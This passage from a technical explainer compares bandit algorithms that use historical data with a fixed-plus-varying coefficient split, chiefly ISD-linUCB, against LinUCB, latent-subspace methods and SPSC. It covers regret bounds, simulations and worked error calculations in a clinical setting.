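When the learner has to estimate everything, its bound is lower than LinUCB's only if the history is at least about 2.4 times as long as the online period. With 8,000 historical rounds, the advantage disappears once θ_t stays constant for more than about 3,300 rounds. By then LinUCB has enough current data, while the bound for ISD-linUCB still includes errors from the historical data.

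"Neither known" slightly overstates the result, because the theorem assumes that the learner has correctly labelled every direction as fixed or varying, and covers only the error in estimating where those directions point. It also assumes that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T0, as it would if the covariance matrix were constant. Because the covariances change here, Lazzaretto and colleagues checked the assumption in a simulation, where it held approximately.

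They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general than order p_res√T, even if it knows the subspaces and β. In their construction, each varying coefficient is either 1/√T or −1/√T, which is too small for its sign to be reliably inferred from T noisy rewards. For some combination of signs, the learner therefore has a substantial chance, for each coefficient, of acting on the wrong sign in at least half the rounds. Each such mistake loses about 1/√T, so the expected loss over T rounds and p_res coefficients is of order p_res√T. With a long enough history, ISD-linUCB's bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

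### Simulations with a constant θ_t

The published experiments are all simulations with five actions per round. Lazzaretto and colleagues repeated each setting 20 times, and rotated the feature space at random, as in their prediction experiments.

In two of the experiments, the algorithm knew the subspaces but had to estimate β from 2,000 historical rounds before running online for 100 rounds. The results of both matched the theorems' predictions. With p = 10 and p_res equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8, the regret grew roughly in proportion to p_res. When p_res stayed at 2 and p rose from 3 to 10, LinUCB's regret rose linearly, while ISD-linUCB's barely changed.

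In another experiment, the algorithm also had to estimate the subspaces, with p_inv = 7, p_res = 3 and 500 online rounds. ISD-linUCB had lower regret than LinUCB with 1,000, 3,500 and 8,000 historical rounds, and came closer to a version with perfect knowledge as the history grew. With 1,000 historical rounds, the bracket in the bound is 10.7, which gives no reason to expect an advantage, so the bound seems pessimistic, at least for this kind of data.

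Lazzaretto and colleagues also compared ISD-linUCB with sliding-window and discounted versions of LinUCB, which did about as well as plain LinUCB. This comparison doesn't test how well the algorithms track change, because they kept θ_t constant throughout the online period to isolate the benefit of having fewer coefficients to learn. They set the window to T, so it never dropped an observation, and the discount to 0.999, which still gives the oldest observation 61% of its original weight after 500 rounds. For cases where θ_t changes online, they propose using a forgetting method inside the residual subspace, but they don't analyse or test this combination.

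The comparison also favours ISD-linUCB because none of its competitors used the historical data. A simpler algorithm could start from the historical least-squares fit and pull every coefficient towards it, as the linear refit did in the intensive-care study. Like ISD-linUCB, it would start with good estimates of the seven fixed coefficients. Without such a competitor, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from separating the fixed and varying parts and how much comes simply from using historical data.

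The coefficients also varied fairly mildly. According to the published formula, the varying coefficients were positive throughout the history, and the online values were drawn from between 0.5 and 1.5. If the algorithm mislabelled a varying direction as fixed, its outdated estimate would usually still have had the right sign. A simulation in which coefficients change sign would be a harder test.

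### How many recent rounds it takes

A simple approximation shows when relearning δ_t is worth it. Assume uncorrelated features with variance 1, randomly chosen actions, and a θ_t that has been constant for the last n rounds. Assume also that the learner knows β and the subspaces exactly. The expected squared error of the coefficient vector is then about

- |δ|² for β alone
- σ²·p/n for recent data alone
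- σ²·p_res/n for β plus a relearned δ_t

The table shows these errors for p = 10, p_res = 3, σ = 1 and |δ|² = 0.25. These are original calculations, like the others in this part and the next two.

| Recent rounds (n) | β alone | Recent data alone | β plus relearned δ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

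Learning from recent data alone becomes more accurate than β after 40 rounds, but the combination takes only 12. At a clinic where the relationship changes every 30 patients, learning from recent data alone would never become as accurate as β, while the combination would end each period with less than half of β's error. The approximation understates the error of learning from recent data when n is close to p.

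If δ is smaller, relearning takes longer to become worthwhile. For |δ|² = 0.01, the thresholds are 1,000 rounds for recent data alone and 300 for the combination, and θ_t may well have changed again by then.

The penalty λ lets the learner move gradually from using β alone to using β plus the estimate of δ_t, instead of switching suddenly after 12 rounds. It pulls that estimate towards zero, and its influence fades as data accumulate. In this example the best penalty is λ = σ²·p_res/|δ|² = 12, which gives an error of 3/(n + 12). This error is never larger than that of β alone, and it is half as large after 12 rounds. The published experiments used λ = 0.1, which barely shrinks the early estimates. The best value depends on the size of δ, which the learner could probably estimate from how much δ_t varied in the past.

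In practice, the combination also includes errors in β and the subspaces from the historical data. If these add a constant 0.05 to its squared error, the combination beats β alone after 15 rounds, but an estimate from recent data alone overtakes it after 140. Least squares likewise caught up in the prediction experiments as the window grew.

If δ_t drifts in a straight line by v per round, the best window again balances lag against noise. With v = 0.01, the best window is about 58 rounds for recent data alone, with a squared error of 0.26, and 39 rounds for the combination, with a squared error of 0.11. At this speed, relearning everything is slightly worse than ignoring δ_t and using β alone, while relearning only three coefficients removes more than half the error. The combination is better than β alone until v reaches about 0.032, which is 3.3 times the limit for recent data alone.

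Small errors in θ_t reduce reward roughly in proportion to their square, so these figures indicate how good the resulting decisions would be. They leave out the reward lost to exploration, which delays the point at which a learner's *total* reward overtakes that of β alone. With |β| = 1 and |δ| = 0.5, the policy of following β alone loses 0.047 per round. If the learners' regrets were exactly p_res√T and p√T, ISD-linUCB would overtake that policy after about 4,100 rounds and LinUCB after about 45,000. The actual numbers may be far smaller, since the true constants are unknown and the bounds describe bad cases. But if both bounds have the same constant, LinUCB needs about 11 times as many rounds as ISD-linUCB, or (10/3)².

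### Which method suits which kind of change

The comparison so far assumes that β is fixed and that the history is long enough to identify it. The table also covers cases where one of these assumptions fails.

| Type of change | β alone | Recent data alone | β plus relearned δ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift in δ_t | Loses reward at any speed of drift | Accurate with a long memory | Most accurate, if it also forgets old data about δ_t |
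| Jumps in δ_t | Needs no relearning but never adapts | Relearns p coefficients after each jump | Relearns p_res coefficients after each jump |
| Earlier values of δ_t return | Needs no relearning but never adapts | Relearns p coefficients each time | Relearns p_res coefficients each time, unless it stores old values |
| β itself changes | Stays wrong until someone retrains it | Recovers | Stays wrong along the supposedly fixed directions |
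| Little historical data | Unreliable | Unaffected | Can be worse than recent data alone |

No one has proved a regret bound for the combination under slow drift, but existing formulas suggest that a learner with fewer coefficients to estimate can forget faster. With T = 10,000 and B_T = 1, the restart rule of Zhao and colleagues gives a memory of 178 rounds for ten coefficients and 132 for three. The better bound of Hu and colleagues falls from about 4,200 for ten coefficients to 1,500 for three. Both calculations assume perfect knowledge of β and the subspaces.

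For jumps, *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2020) proposes a "multiscale" method that looks for change points. The method beat other leading algorithms in the paper's experiments. A learner that knows β could use such a detector to restart only its estimate of δ_t. The detector would have to distinguish a jump in δ_t from a change in β, because a change in β calls for a full restart.

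In the earlier example with ten alternating seasons of 1,000 rounds, relearning all ten coefficients every season gave a regret of order 3,200, and storing their summer and winter values gave about 1,400. If only three directions vary with the season, a partial restart that relearns those three every season gives about 950, and the learner doesn't have to recognise which season it is in. Storing the summer and winter values of δ_t would reduce the regret to about 420.

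If β itself changes, forgetting methods have a clear advantage because they do not assume it is fixed. ISD-linUCB can recompute β, but it gives every past round the same weight, so adding 500 new rounds to a history of 8,000 moves the estimate only about 6% of the way to the new value. A clinic that replaces its laboratory equipment would do better to discard the old β than to wait for new rounds to correct it.

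### How the split can fail

A direction labelled as fixed may have varied all along, or may have started to vary recently, and relearning δ_t can't correct its outdated coefficient. If the current coefficient differs from its historical average by g, the direction adds g² to the squared error, whereas relearning it would add about σ²/n after n rounds. With σ = 1, relearning is better after four rounds if g = 0.5, but only after 100 if g = 0.1. So treating a direction as fixed when its coefficient barely changes can be sensible over short periods. The main risk is that a direction looked stable throughout the history and then changed a lot.

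Poor exploration in the history, which shows up as a low λ0, also weakens the guarantee. The theorems require λ0 to be above zero, so the log must contain some variation along every direction. Even a moderately low λ0 has a large effect. With λ0 = 0.1 instead of 1, the bracket for 8,000 historical rounds rises from 5.7 to 16.8, and the bound falls below LinUCB's only with about 31,000 historical rounds. The bound may be too pessimistic when the log lacks variation only along directions that the learner relearns anyway.

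A *good* earlier policy can make the fixed part harder to find, because the features of the actions it chose must be uncorrelated between the two subspaces.

Suppose each round offers five actions, whose features x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal. The reward is x₁ + δ_t·x₂ plus noise. In a log of random actions, x₁ and x₂ would be uncorrelated. But suppose the earlier policy always picked the best action, which is the one with the largest x₁ + x₂ when δ_t = 1. Among the logged actions, x₁·x₂ then averages 0.4 instead of 0, and x₁² averages 1.4. Regressing the reward on x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 + 0.4/1.4, or about 1.29, instead of the true value of 1.

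This error does not average out when δ_t reverses, because the policy reverses too. With δ_t = −1, the average of x₁·x₂ becomes −0.4 and the effect of x₂ is also negative, so the estimate is again 1.29. More history of this kind would only tighten the estimate around the wrong value.

This calculation assumes that the learner is given the right subspaces. If it had to estimate them from the same log, it would get the uncorrelated directions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The coefficients of both change with δ_t, so it would identify no fixed part. ISD-linUCB would then be no better than LinUCB. This failure is safer than a biased β, but it makes no use of the history.

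The published simulations avoid the problem because the historical actions were random. The proof partly avoids it by assumption, since it requires the two sets of features to be uncorrelated and applies an inequality for independent observations to the historical rounds. But Lazzaretto and colleagues describe the history as the output of a bandit agent, and the rounds aren't independent if that agent was learning from past rewards. A possible remedy is to weight each record by 1/π_log, as in the method for learning invariant policies from logs. This again requires the earlier policy to have given every action some minimum probability.

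In *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2024) study a related model, where the log contains many short sequences, such as treatment records of different patients, and a hidden state determines each patient's coefficients. They prove that if the earlier policy acted on the hidden state, no method is guaranteed to recover the subspace that contains the coefficients from the log, even with unlimited data. The proof constructs two problems that produce identical logs, although an action that earns the maximum in one earns nothing in the other. The same can happen if the contexts depend on the hidden state, or on each other within a sequence. They therefore assume data like those from randomised trials or A/B tests (experiments in which a website shows users different versions at random).

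### When the whole coefficient vector is low-dimensional

Kausik and colleagues instead reduce the number of coefficients by assuming that every patient's coefficient vector lies in the same subspace of dimension q, which is much smaller than p. No part of the vector has to be the same for everyone. Directions outside this subspace have no effect on the reward, whereas in ISD-linUCB's model the directions outside the residual subspace can have a large effect, but it is always given by β.

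The two structures are closely related, because θ_t = β + δ_t always lies in the subspace spanned by β and the residual directions, which has dimension p_res + 1. With p_res = 3, a low-dimensional method would have to learn four coefficients online instead of three. The extra coefficient is the amount of β in θ_t, which ISD-linUCB treats as known. But the low-dimensional method doesn't need the fixed and varying features to be uncorrelated, and it would still work if all of β were scaled up or down.

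In their review of related work, Lazzaretto and colleagues describe an even more similar method, developed by Bilaj and colleagues in 2024. It learns from a series of tasks whose coefficient vectors vary around a common average, but hardly at all along some directions.

To find the subspace, Kausik and colleagues split each logged sequence into odd and even steps and estimate the coefficients from each half. They then average the products of the two estimates over many patients, which cancels out the noise because it is independent between the halves. After they correct for actions that a short sequence doesn't cover, the main directions of this average span the subspace. The method can therefore find the subspace even when each patient's record is too short to estimate that patient's coefficients well, as long as there are enough patients.

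Online, their LOCAL-UCB algorithm considers only coefficient vectors that are plausible according to both the log and the patient's own data. With N logged sequences, its regret is of order

min{ p√T, q√T · (1 + √(pT/(qN))) }

This bound omits a factor for how well the log covers actions and hidden states. Unlike the bound for ISD-linUCB, it never exceeds the usual p√T, so a poor history can't make the guarantee worse than LinUCB's. But the algorithm has to search over possible subspaces in every round, which takes too much computing time.

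Their practical version, ProBALL-UCB, uses the estimated subspace only while its estimated cumulative error is smaller than the regret from learning all p coefficients, then continues as ordinary LinUCB. ISD-linUCB could use a similar rule, which would help when errors in the subspaces outweigh the benefit of learning fewer coefficients. The rule wouldn't necessarily detect a direction wrongly labelled as fixed, because the error bound comes from the historical data, in which that direction looked fixed.

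Kausik and colleagues tested ProBALL-UCB on film recommendations, using MovieLens ratings. They reduced the ratings to 200 features with coefficients in an 18-dimensional subspace, and estimated that subspace from 5,000 simulated sequences of 50 recommendations each. In each round, the algorithm chose among 20 films. It did at least as well as LinUCB with every setting they tried. Two methods that sorted users into 18 clusters started slightly better but typically kept losing reward at a steady rate, because the clusters didn't fit individual users closely enough. The rewards came from the fitted low-dimensional model, so the test shows that the algorithm can exploit such a structure but doesn't show that people's tastes have one.

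The fallback rule was also hard to calibrate. In one setting, ProBALL-UCB abandoned the subspace after about 70 rounds. Under the published rule, that timing implies an error bound of about 48, although the error can never exceed 1. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds can be far too cautious and that users have to tune a discount factor online.

The subspace may also change. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Catching a Moving Subspace*, study bandits where θ_t lies in a q-dimensional subspace that shifts at unknown times. They cite a re-analysis of the warfarin data that found three hidden groups of patients, with dose-response coefficients that change sign between groups. Historical data alone isn't enough here, since the old subspace may no longer apply.

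Their algorithm, SPSC, takes random "probe" actions at intervals to find the current subspace. The expected square of a reward, minus the variance of the noise, equals the expected square of x·θ_t. Probes in many random directions therefore reveal which directions θ_t occupies, even if its sign keeps changing. Between probes, the algorithm runs a sliding-window version of LinUCB with q coefficients. The main theorem assumes that the learner knows when the subspace shifts, and gives a regret of order

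q√T + T^(2/3) + W·V

where W is the window length and V is the distance that θ_t travels between shifts. A variant of the algorithm detects the shifts by comparing recent probes with earlier ones.

The T^(2/3) term comes from the probes and from errors in the estimated subspace. If the subspace stays the same for 1,000 rounds, the theory suggests probing in about 100 of them, ignoring constants. Khosravi and Huo compare this term with the reduction in the bound from learning q coefficients instead of p, and find that SPSC is worthwhile only if p − q is larger than about T^(1/6). With p = 10 and q = 4, SPSC has the lower bound for up to about 47,000 rounds if the number of shifts stays small. Over longer horizons, relearning all ten coefficients does. In their experiments on eleven benchmarks, including two partly simulated clinical datasets, SPSC beat the other methods whenever p − q was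 large enough by this rule.

The probes have to cover all the directions. When Khosravi and Huo restricted them to some of the directions, regret grew linearly with time, as their theory predicts. In a clinic, these probes would raise the same objection as DARLING's random probes. ISD-linUCB avoids deliberate random probes by assuming that the historical subspaces still apply, but it has no built-in check for when that assumption fails.
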